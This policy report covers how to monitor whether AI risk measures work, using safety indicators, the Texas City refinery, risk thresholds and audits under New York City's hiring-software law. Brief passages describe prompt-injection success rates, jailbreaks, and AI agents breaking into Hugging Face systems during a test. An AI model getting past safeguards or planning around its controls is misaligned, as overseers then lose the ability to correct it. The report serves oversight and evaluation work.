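# Monitoring whether measures against AI risk work, and deciding whether to scale, change or drop them

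## What it means for a measure against AI risk to work

In this report, a "measure" is anything a company or government does to reduce a risk from AI. Both have adopted many in recent years. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons. Legislatures have passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips.

Those responsible for a measure against AI risk must eventually decide whether to extend, change or end it. For example, a legislator may face this decision at the review date set in a statute, and a company's safety team may have to decide before launching a new model whether last year's filters are still good enough. A sound decision depends on whether the measure has reduced harm, and for most measures against AI risk nobody can yet tell with much confidence.

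Monitoring and evaluation are the two ways of finding out whether a measure works. Monitoring is the continuous collection of data on a measure and on the risk it addresses. An evaluation is a study, at a given time, of whether the measure achieved its aim and why. AI researchers also use "evaluation" for a test of what a model can do, which is more clearly called a "model test". The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) also distinguishes the two. It defines an impact evaluation as a systematic assessment of whether, how far, how and why an intervention produced its intended impacts, and excludes the testing of AI systems against technical benchmarks. The guidance mostly concerns government use of AI, such as a chatbot on a public website, rather than measures against AI risk. Its methods apply to those measures too, since according to the guidance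 the principles of robust evaluation are the same for AI as for any other programme.

### The results chain

A results chain states the steps by which a measure should reduce harm: resources pay for an activity, the activity changes someone's behaviour, and the changed behaviour reduces harm. The British guidance calls for a fuller version, a "Theory of Change", which also sets out the mechanism behind each step, the assumptions it rests on, the current evidence for those assumptions and possible side effects.

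Some laws, such as New York City's, require bias audits of hiring software. The software ranks job applicants, and it may have learned from past hiring decisions to score some groups lower for reasons unrelated to the job. Such a law is meant to work in steps. Employers commission audits, and the auditors compare how often the software selects people from different groups and find flaws. The vendor then changes the software, and fewer people miss out on a job because of a faulty ranking.

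Each link can fail while the others hold. Employers may decide that the law does not cover their software, or wait to see whether anyone enforces it. An auditor may lack data on applicants' ethnicity, or pool data from many employers and so miss a fault that appears at only one of them. If the law requires only an audit, a vendor can get a bad result and keep selling the software. Even if the vendor fixes the ranking, hiring managers may keep rejecting the same people at interview.

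These losses compound. Suppose 100 employers use flawed software. Half of them commission an audit, the audits catch the flaw in 60% of cases, and vendors repair half of the flaws that auditors report. That leaves 50 audits, 30 findings and 15 repairs. If enforcement led every employer to commission an audit, repairs would double to 30, but 70 employers would still be using flawed software. Meanwhile, the easiest figure for an official to collect, the share of employers with an audit on file, would rise from 50% to 100%.

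The chain also leaves out the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the measure. Some vendors would have repaired their software anyway, for fear of a discrimination suit, so only the additional repairs can be attributed to the law.

### Implementation failure and theory failure

When a measure fails, the right response depends on why. In an implementation failure, the people responsible do not carry the measure out, as when employers never commission the audits the law requires. In a theory failure, they carry it out but the expected effect does not follow, as when every employer pays for an audit and every vendor acts on it, but the same applicants are still wrongly rejected. Better enforcement or more money can fix an implementation failure, but a measure based on a mistaken theory has to be redesigned or dropped. An official who looks only at the number of applicants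 wrongly rejected cannot tell which failure occurred, and may repeal a good law that nobody obeyed or hire inspectors to enforce one that cannot work.

Some failures are hard to classify as failures of implementation or of theory. Suppose the audits find flaws and the vendors ignore them. If the law required vendors to fix the flaws, this is an implementation failure. If the drafters assumed that bad publicity would push vendors to fix them, it is a theory failure, because the publicity occurred but didn't have that effect. The classification depends on how the drafters expected the measure to work, which is a reason to write down the expected chain of effects before the results arrive.

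With AI, outsiders often cannot see whether anyone carried the measure out. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows who have written papers with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" inside the laboratories. This is testimony, and they give no count of how often it happens. But if they are right, someone studying the laboratories' incidents from outside could conclude that the safeguards do not work when nobody had switched them on.

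*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems by a related distinction. Some persist because scientists do not agree on what works, and more research helps only with these. Others persist because companies do not apply what scientists already agree on, or because AI safety practices clash with established risk management.

### Efficacy and effectiveness

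Medical researchers also distinguish efficacy, which is how well a measure works under test conditions, from effectiveness, which is how well it works in actual use. A drug can work well in a trial with selected and closely supervised patients, but much less well for people who forget half their doses.

*Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, applies the comparison with drug approval to AI. It argues that tests of a foundation model (a general model on which other companies build products) reveal very little about the safety of an app built on it, because safety also depends on the setting and on how the app shapes its users' behaviour. Some experimental evidence supports this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and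 empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models.

For safeguards, the gap also arises because people try to get round them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the same series, reports on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to defeat its safeguards. Sophisticated attackers succeeded about half of the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be just under 7%. A test that tried each attack once would then show the safeguard stopping 93% of attacks, even though it stops only half of the attackers who make ten attempts. Real attackers learn from their failures,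 so assuming independence makes the safeguard look better than it is. Which figure is closer to the safeguard's effectiveness depends on how persistent actual attackers are, which a laboratory test cannot determine.

### Who can observe each kind of measure

Safeguards are technical measures built into or around a model, such as refusal training and filters on what users type. The developer can see the most about how they perform because it holds the logs. Outside researchers can attack the public version of a model, but Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 report that the leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run their own copy, so even the developer can't see what happens. Users can also remove the safeguards from their copies.

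A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities require which protections. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. For the most part, only a company's staff know whether it follows its framework. External assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because no standardised audit exists.

Laws are easier to follow, at least at the start of the chain, because the text is public and a regulator may have the power to demand documents. The harm is harder to see because, for example, a rejected applicant may never learn that a program ranked her. With export controls, the licensing authority sees the applications and the chip makers see their own sales, but neither record includes smuggled chips. The ultimate aim is to keep a rival state from gaining some military or technical capability, and even intelligence agencies can only estimate whether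 that has worked.

### The evidence so far

For all four kinds, the early links of the chain are easier to observe than the last one, so it is tempting to report only those. The Ada Lovelace Institute found this habit in a related field in its May 2026 briefing on claims that AI makes the British public sector more productive. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), a summary by an associate director of the institute, reports that most studies measured time or money saved but did not connect those savings to the outcomes that matter, such as better services. Some asked workers to estimate how much time AI had saved them but didn't let them answer that a task had taken longer. Sumedha Deshmukh, the briefing's lead author, says in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) that the evidence is much more mixed than the headline figures suggest.

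The briefing is about productivity, so it isn't evidence that measures against AI risk fail, but the same substitution is easy to make in AI governance. Like time savings, published frameworks, filed audits and trained staff can be counted immediately, but they don't directly measure reduced harm. The World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis*, which surveyed the tools governments use to measure and reduce AI risks, warns that these tools could create "a false sense of confidence" unless someone also measures whether they work.

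The broadest judgement comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts help produce, including nominees of more than 30 countries. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across AI's varied real-world uses. They called the effectiveness of company safety frameworks uncertain and thought it too early to assess in detail how new laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, would affect actual risks. Three months earlier, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the series, had written that it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms".

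A measure whose effect is uncertain may still work. Developers reported that the success rate of prompt injection had been falling. But the link between results like this and less harm in the world is missing, and the literature on risk management has not supplied it. Ziosi and colleagues' survey of open problems leaves out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable.

### Why AI is harder than most regulated risks

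AI developers replace their models within months, so a study of a safeguard may soon be out of date. A study of seat belts stays useful for much longer, because a car stays on the road for a decade or more. Bengio and colleagues attribute the gaps in evidence partly to the pace of AI development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or gather systematic data on them.

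Conclusions become outdated just as fast. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository for AI models, during a cybersecurity test. By September, a United Nations scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio was treating loss of control as a practical problem. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

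The worst harms are also rare, or have not happened at all, so counting them is a poor way to judge any measure. Suppose that a catastrophe would occur on average once in 20 years, and that a new law halves the rate. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 78% without the law and 88% with it. Five such years would therefore be almost no evidence that the law works, even though it halves the rate.

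Developers know what went into a model, what problems arose in training and how it performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. The problem may be growing. The IAPP's *Can AI governance catch up to innovation* reports that data transparency is declining, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field.

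Finally, some mistakes would be permanent. A company that releases the weights of a dangerous model cannot recall them, whereas a transport ministry that raises a speed limit can watch the casualty figures and lower it again. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed.

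AI is easier to study than most regulated products in one respect. The British *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* notes that whoever delivers a digital service can often control who receives it and when, which makes randomised trials more practical than they are for a new road. The guidance is about AI tools, but a developer has the same control over a filter that runs on its own servers. It could switch on a new version for a random half of its users and compare the two halves, at least for harms that are common enough to count and mild enough to risk.

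### The steps of the work

Checking whether a measure works and acting on the result involves several steps, roughly in order. The first is to choose indicators, including those for how dangerous a model is (key risk indicators) and how well a protection works (key control indicators), and to set the levels that should trigger action. The next is to check that the people responsible are carrying out the measure, since testing a safeguard that nobody has switched on is wasted effort. Testers then try to break the safeguard. Incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) reveal failures that the testers did not think of.

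The next step, and the hardest, is to estimate what the measure changed compared with what would have happened without it. A decision rule then states in advance which results will lead to scaling, keeping, changing or dropping the measure. Whoever writes the rule also has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. Regulators of roads, medicines and airport security have decades of practice with these steps. AI companies and governments have already begun to revise their own measures, often without such a rule.

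## Choosing indicators and setting thresholds

An indicator is something people can measure that stands in for something they can't, such as the chance of a catastrophe. A threshold is the level of an indicator at which someone has to act. Chemical companies have used both for decades. Like AI companies, they can't judge their safety by the absence of disasters, because a plant can run for 20 years without an explosion and still be unable to prevent one.

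### Leading and lagging indicators

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), also known as HSG254, is an influential guide that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote with the chemical industry's trade association. The guide says that too many companies measured safety mainly by counting failures, so they didn't learn that a protection had decayed until something went wrong. Before then, their senior managers often believed it was working.

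HSE's method gives each important protection both lagging and leading indicators, a combination it calls "dual assurance". For an inspection programme that keeps worn parts from failing, managers first write down what success would look like, for example that no safety-critical equipment breaks down because a part has worn out. They then choose a lagging indicator that shows whether they have achieved that outcome, such as the number of these breakdowns, including harmless ones. Next they identify which activities must go right to achieve the outcome and choose a leading indicator for each, such as the percentage of safety-critical equipment that engineers inspect on schedule.

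Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the point at which a shortfall goes to senior management. HSE wants the management team to set it, not the person who does the work. An engineer who is behind on inspections, for example, would benefit from a generous tolerance.

The two indicators are most informative when they disagree. If every inspection is on time and equipment still breaks down, the programme probably doesn't work, which is a theory failure as described in the previous section. If inspections are late and nothing breaks, HSE concludes that managers are probably measuring an activity too far from the protection that matters. For instance, they may be counting how many workers have finished induction training when safety depends on whether those workers are competent at one particular process. This conclusion seems too relaxed where breakdowns are rare, because the lack of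 breakdowns can also be luck. HSE points out that chance often decides whether a failure ends in a minor incident or a catastrophe.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a stack open to the air, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. These figures come from *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

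BP's Texas City refinery was a safe place to work before its explosion, by the measure BP watched most closely. Its rate of recordable injuries was a third of the industry average, according to *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009). In 2004 the rate improved so much that BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus. Three people had died at the site that year, but the official injury rate excludes deaths.

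At the board's urging, BP commissioned an independent review led by James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions. Injury rates mostly reflect accidents that hurt one worker at a time, such as falls and vehicle crashes. Explosions have different causes and are too rare to affect the rate. Hopkins observes that nobody in aviation would judge an airline's flight safety by its staff injury rate.

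BP also had more relevant figures, including a count of "losses of containment" (leaks and other escapes of hazardous material), which rose at Texas City from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. Nobody's bonus depended on that count. Over the same two years, the refinery's number of overdue inspections, a leading indicator, fell from 2,105 to 1,788. That decline may be partly an artefact of gaps in the inspection records, but a manager who followed only the leading indicator would have seen a modest improvement while losses of containment rose by half.

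BP's refineries also counted overdue inspections in different ways. Toledo counted every overdue point where inspectors measure the thickness of a pipe wall, and reported 1,803 at the end of 2005. Carson reported 362 overdue piping systems, each containing many such points. Cherry Point reported almost no overdue inspections, but the Baker panel's consultants found several overdue vessels and numerous overdue piping inspections there. Staff pooled the figures as they passed them up the company, so the formal reports to the refining and marketing division no longer showed individual refineries. HSE's guide instead suggests traffic lights, similar to the US nuclear regulator's colour bands, with the company's light turning red if any site's light is red.

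BP had learned about this problem five years earlier. After three incidents in 2000 at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, British inspectors criticised its reliance on injury figures, and BP acknowledged that such figures could "provide a false sense of security". In its final report, quoted by the trade magazine EHS Today in *CSB* (2007), the investigation board found that the American workplace regulator, OSHA, had focused on sites with high injury rates and so paid less attention to rarer, catastrophic accidents.

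An AI developer that halves the number of rude or false answers its users complain about could wrongly conclude that its models are becoming safer. Such answers are common and easy to count, but the training that stops a chatbot from insulting people may do nothing to stop it from helping a user build a weapon.

### Counting events that happen often enough

Hopkins thinks the distinction between leading and lagging indicators matters much less than its popularity suggests. He found that neither HSE nor the Baker panel uses the terms consistently. An alarm that fails during a routine test counts as a leading indicator in one part of HSE's guide and as a lagging one in another. The panel faulted BP for relying on lagging indicators, but its own main proposal, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and injuries from the refining process, was also a lagging indicator. Hopkins argues that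 BP's injury rate was a poor indicator because it measured the wrong hazard.

Hopkins asks whether an event happens often enough to have a meaningful rate. If it does, that rate is the best evidence available. If not, managers should go back along the chain of events only as far as they must to find something they can count. The right measure depends on scale, since a whole industry may have a meaningful death rate while a single site goes for years without a death. When Hopkins wrote, well over 10,000 miners a year were dying in Chinese coal mines, by his figure. If the mines had doubled their safety audits and the death rate had stayed the same, he would have concluded that safety had not improved.

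He distinguishes three things that an indicator can count. The chemical plant examples below are his, and the AI examples apply the same idea to a filter against misuse.

| What the indicator counts | Chemical plant | AI misuse filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Share of planned attack tests done before launch |
| Failures found by testing | Share of alarms that fail a test | Share of test attacks that get past the filter |
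| Failures in use | Alarms that fail in operation | Dangerous requests from real users that the model fulfilled |

Hopkins prefers to count failures in use wherever they are common enough. This is harder for AI than for pipes, where leaks are visible, because a user who has tricked a model into helping has every reason to keep quiet. A developer finds only the misuse that its own monitoring detects, so a low count can mean that the filter works well or that the monitoring works badly.

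Even visible events need careful definition. The Baker panel's definition of a fire included a burning vehicle parked beside an operating unit but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin. Anyone who counts jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) also has to decide whether to include partial answers, or answers that can be found in any library.

After the Texas City refinery explosion, the American oil industry agreed on common definitions for safety indicators. Its standard, API RP 754, came out in 2010 and sorts the indicators into four tiers. According to the CSB, the top two are suitable for nationwide public reporting, and the other two are for use inside each plant.

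### Risk tolerance, risk indicators and control indicators

The hazard in a chemical tank stays much the same from year to year, so most of HSE's indicators concern the protections around it. The hazard an AI developer manages grows with each more capable model, so last year's protections may no longer be enough. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the hazard and the protections separately and tying both to a stated limit on risk. Most of them work at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management.

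The risk tolerance is the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Preferably, the developer states it as a probability and a severity per unit of time, such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe it instead, as in "no more than 10% chance per year" that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. American aviation has used such a limit since the 1980s. The Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

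Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. When they wrote, no AI developer had explicitly stated its risk tolerance. Each had accepted some level of risk through its choice of protections, but outsiders couldn't know what that level was.

Next, the developer builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how harm could occur, with a probability for each step. The developer uses it to set thresholds for two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, usually an AI model's score on a dangerous task. Some KRIs track things outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well the protections work. It might be the share of attacks that a filter stops, or a graded level of security against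 theft of the AI model.

The thresholds come in pairs. If the KRI reaches a certain value, the KCI must reach a corresponding one. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must keep the model at a specified security level so that the risk of $500 million in damage stays below 1% per year. A developer that cannot reach the required KCI must pause development until it can.

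The developer would set these thresholds before the final training run. Trends from smaller models can help predict which KRI thresholds the new model will cross, and some protections take a long time to build. The developer is also under less commercial pressure at that point than a week before launch. It keeps measuring both indicators during training and after release.

### Why any two determine the third

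A simple invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose people make 200 attempts a year to use a model for a serious attack, and that each attempt would have a 0.001 chance of success if nothing stopped it. Without a safeguard, the expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. A safeguard that stops a share *s* of the attempts reduces this to

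$$\text{expected harms per year} = 200 \times 0.001 \times (1 - s)$$

If the tolerance is 0.01 expected harms a year, the safeguard may let through at most 0.01 / 0.2, or 5%, of the attempts, so it has to stop at least 95%. In the scheme's terms, the chance of success corresponds to the KRI and the share stopped is the KCI.

If a new model doubles the chance of success to 0.002, the expected harm without a safeguard rises to 0.4, and the safeguard has to stop 97.5% of attempts instead of 95%. The share of attempts that get through has to halve, and it has to halve again with every further doubling. After five doublings in total, the safeguard could let through only one attempt in 640.

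The same equation can be solved for its other quantities. A developer whose best safeguard stops 90% of attempts can stay within the tolerance only if the chance of success is at most 0.0005, so it would have to keep the more dangerous model off the market. Campos and colleagues consider this the usual situation, since few protections exist against the gravest risks and developers can mostly adjust only the capability of their models. A developer that sells the new model with the old 95% safeguard has accepted 0.02 expected harms a year, even if it has never written down a tolerance.

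Two values determine the third only while the rest of the risk model stays fixed. If the number of attempts rises from 200 to 400, the required share rises to 97.5% even though the AI model hasn't changed. The scheme therefore also needs indicators from outside the company.

The multiplication also assumes that the safeguard stops dangerous attempts as often as hopeless ones. Suppose that 190 of the 200 attempts come from amateurs with no chance of success, and ten from experts who each have a 2% chance. The expected harm is still 0.2. A filter that stops every amateur but no expert scores 95%, yet it leaves the expected harm unchanged, at 20 times the tolerance. The KCI should therefore give more weight to attacks by people capable of carrying out the rest of the plan.

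### What developers can measure and what they guess

The tolerance is a choice, so it can't be measured. Of the other inputs, the share of attempts that a safeguard stops is the easiest to measure, at least in tests. But the safeguard may stop a smaller share of attempts by real attackers than it does in tests.

Developers can partly measure the number of attempts by searching their logs for suspicious requests, but they can't tell how many they have missed, and a flagged request may come from a novelist or a student. For open-weight models, they have no logs to search.

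The chance that an attempt succeeds is mostly an expert guess. A developer can measure how many hacking tasks its model solves, but turning that score into a probability of real damage takes judgement. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts might say, for example, which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would serve as the key risk indicator (KRI), though their link to real-world risk would still depend on the experts' judgement. In a footnote to their fictional example, Campos and colleagues concede that such links between capability and risk remain hard to establish with current methods.

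The guess strongly affects how effective the safeguard must be. Suppose the experts' estimates in the invented example range from 0.0001 to 0.01, a factor of ten in each direction. The safeguard would then need to stop half of the attempts at the low end and 99.5% at the high end. More precise tests of the safeguard would not narrow that range.

A developer that releases a model without the calculation is still relying on some view about the chance of success. Writing the number down lets outsiders dispute it and shows which disagreement matters most. But the calculation can also make guesses look scientific, and a company could misuse it by picking the estimate that its existing safeguard already satisfies. A sensible developer would publish the whole range of estimates and set the KCI threshold near the demanding end. It should not present the result as a measured level of risk.

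### How indicators go wrong

Goodhart's law, as usually stated, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Hopkins describes how this happens with safety indicators. Once pay or reputation depends on an indicator, people have a reason to manage the indicator instead of the danger. Managers rewarded for the number of workers they train can shorten the course to train more people, and those judged by how many audit findings they resolve can resolve them carelessly. Because managers can do this in good conscience, counts of safety work are especially easy to distort.

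The incentive needn't be large. At Texas City, safety determined only 10% of most workers' bonuses and cost-cutting determined 50%, yet reported injuries fell to very low levels. Hopkins suspects that praise and pride mattered as much as money. He still supports tying executives' pay to indicators of major hazards, but would choose those indicators with great care.

Hopkins considers failure rates safer indicators than counts of activity, because a manager who wants to improve a failure rate without improving the equipment has to lie about it. That argument is weaker for AI, because the share of attacks that a filter stops depends on which attacks the testers choose. A developer can train the filter on a published list of attacks and then truthfully report that it stops nearly all of them, even though it may do no better than before against other attacks.

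An indicator can also track the wrong quantity without anyone gaming it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of the models' general capability, and found that many of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. On a benchmark like that, a developer can show progress on safety merely by releasing a more capable model. The models in that study are now old, but anyone can repeat the comparison on current ones before adopting a benchmark. A benchmark that tracks capability may still be useful, since a more capable model may really make fewer harmful mistakes. But it is a poor KCI because it would rise together with the KRI, so the protections would seem to improve just as the model became more dangerous.

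The World Privacy Forum surveyed governments' tools for AI risk, which range from questionnaires to software, and found that some recommend or use measurement methods in settings they don't suit. It compares this to the "off-label" use of a medicine. Its researchers were particularly worried about tools that produce a score, because scores look easy to interpret but rarely are. An official who follows such a tool faithfully can still get a wrong score and be able to cite a government document to support it.

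### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to measure each link of the results chain in several ways. A developer that reports the share of attacks its filter stops should also report how many legitimate requests the filter refuses, since a filter that blocks everything stops 100% of attacks. It can add the number of successful attacks that investigators later find in the logs. But HSE warns that managers soon lose interest in a long list, and recommends a few indicators for the main risks. Indicators can also fail for the same reason. If the developer searches its logs with the same software that runs the filter, the search will miss any attack that gets past the filter.

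Another option is to withhold the indicator from the people it measures, as examiners do with exam questions. An outside body could keep a private set of attacks and tell the developer only the overall result. Campos and colleagues want independent third parties to vet a developer's tests and run their own, though they don't ask for the tests to be secret. One drawback of secrecy is that engineers need to see a successful attack to fix the weakness, and once they have seen it, it no longer tests whether the filter can handle something new. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the test.

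The people responsible can also check from time to time whether an indicator still moves with the outcome it stands for. BP could have done this by comparing two figures it already had for Texas City, the injury rate and the rising number of leaks. HSE recommends reviewing all indicators every few years, and sooner for a new high-risk process. An AI developer would have to do it for each major model, because every new model may now pass a benchmark that separated dangerous models from harmless ones last year.

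This check needs outcomes to compare with, and there are hardly any for the worst harms. A developer can still compare its filter's test results with the misuse it later discovers, which may be common enough to measure. But while serious attacks stay rare, experts will have to estimate the chance that a serious attempt succeeds.

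## Checking whether rules and commitments are carried out

To judge what a measure achieves, evaluators need to know whether people follow it. Suppose a city law would halve wrongful rejections of job applicants at any employer that obeys it, but only 5% of employers do. If all employers are about the same size, wrongful rejections across the city fall by 2.5%, too little to distinguish from normal variation in hiring. A researcher who saw only the total could conclude that the law wouldn't work even if employers obeyed it, mistaking an implementation failure for a theory failure.

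Officials and researchers can check whether companies follow a rule by reading what the companies publish or by examining a sample of them closely. They can also make test calls, posing as members of the public to see how an office responds. An independent auditor can inspect internal records and question staff. Researchers and government auditors have between them tried all of these methods on New York City's law on hiring software, and each missed something.

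### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* in November 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants and employees up for promotion. An employer may use one for a New York job only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it uses such a tool. An employer can be fined between $500 and $1,500 a day for each violation.

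The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a tool may be discriminating.

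Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms this in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer whose audit goes badly can keep using the software under this law, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The drafters relied on publicity instead. They expected job seekers to avoid employers with biased software, and employers to switch to fairer tools to attract applicants and prevent lawsuits.

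The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a human recruiter. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each gives to the output. Each employer assesses its own use, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that assessment.

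### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a dedicated job seeker might. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in the city.

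The study doesn't show that the 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer may use no such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, since the profession is new, or may have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that have complied, but not those that haven't, because nobody knows how many the law covers.

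Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it uses such tools but, to comply with the law, not for jobs in New York City. The law changed this company's behaviour, but from the outside it looks the same as a company that ignores the law, so counting published audits would miss the effect.

In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors told the same research group in separate interviews that many tools, and perhaps most, fail the rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the study began, one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't reply when the researchers asked about the report, which it may have removed because it had stopped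 using the software.

Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense, because a single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff win a much larger discrimination case. The researchers can't prove that employers are doing this. But if employers with bad results have the strongest reason not to publish them, published audits are a poor guide to the software that employers actually use.

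### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every published audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry estimate. The law doesn't cover all such software, so this gap doesn't measure how many companies broke it.

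The researchers spent much of their effort searching for audits, because the city keeps no public register of them. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. Without copies of past audits, nobody can tell whether a tool is getting fairer, which was the purpose of the law.

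The audits also lacked demographic data, because many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity and the city forbids auditors from inferring them. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for the missing data, they found that tools that seemed to pass the four-fifths rule could often be failing it.

In their example, the tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.8. Suppose another 100 people, 40 men and 60 women, applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced 20 of the men and 10 of the women. The true selection rates are then 70 out of 140 for men (0.5) and 50 out of 160 for women (about 0.31), a ratio of about 0.63. The auditor, who sees only the first 200 people, still reports 0.8. An official reading the published summary could tell that some data were missing, but not whether they would have raised or lowered the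 ratio.

### The State Comptroller's audit

The department has relied mainly on complaints to find employers that break the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, examined how well this worked between July 2023 and June 2025 and concluded that the city's enforcement was ineffective (Audit Report 2024-N-6, December 2025).

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's general information line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of their test calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The system didn't record most of the calls as complaints about hiring software.

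The department had received very few complaints and had not looked into why. The test calls suggest one reason. Another possible reason is that an employer that illegally gives no notice also keeps applicants from learning that they have grounds to complain. Test calls can't distinguish between these explanations because they show what happens once someone complains, but not how many people had grounds to.

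The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Nobody had investigated these to a conclusion, and one company can have several violations, so the figure doesn't mean that 17 companies broke the law.

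Even so, a difference between one and 17 for the same companies is hard to explain by judgement alone. The department had written a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews, but its reviewers didn't use it. The department acknowledged that it had little technical expertise, yet the reviewers didn't consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

The sample was also weak because the 32 companies came from lists, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published audits. Reviewing them could reveal bad audits but not missing ones, which are the more basic breach. To find missing audits, the department would need to take a random sample of employers and ask each what software it uses and how. Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave the department no power to look for breaches this way. According to Timko and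 Schmidt, however, the Comptroller's office found that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it.

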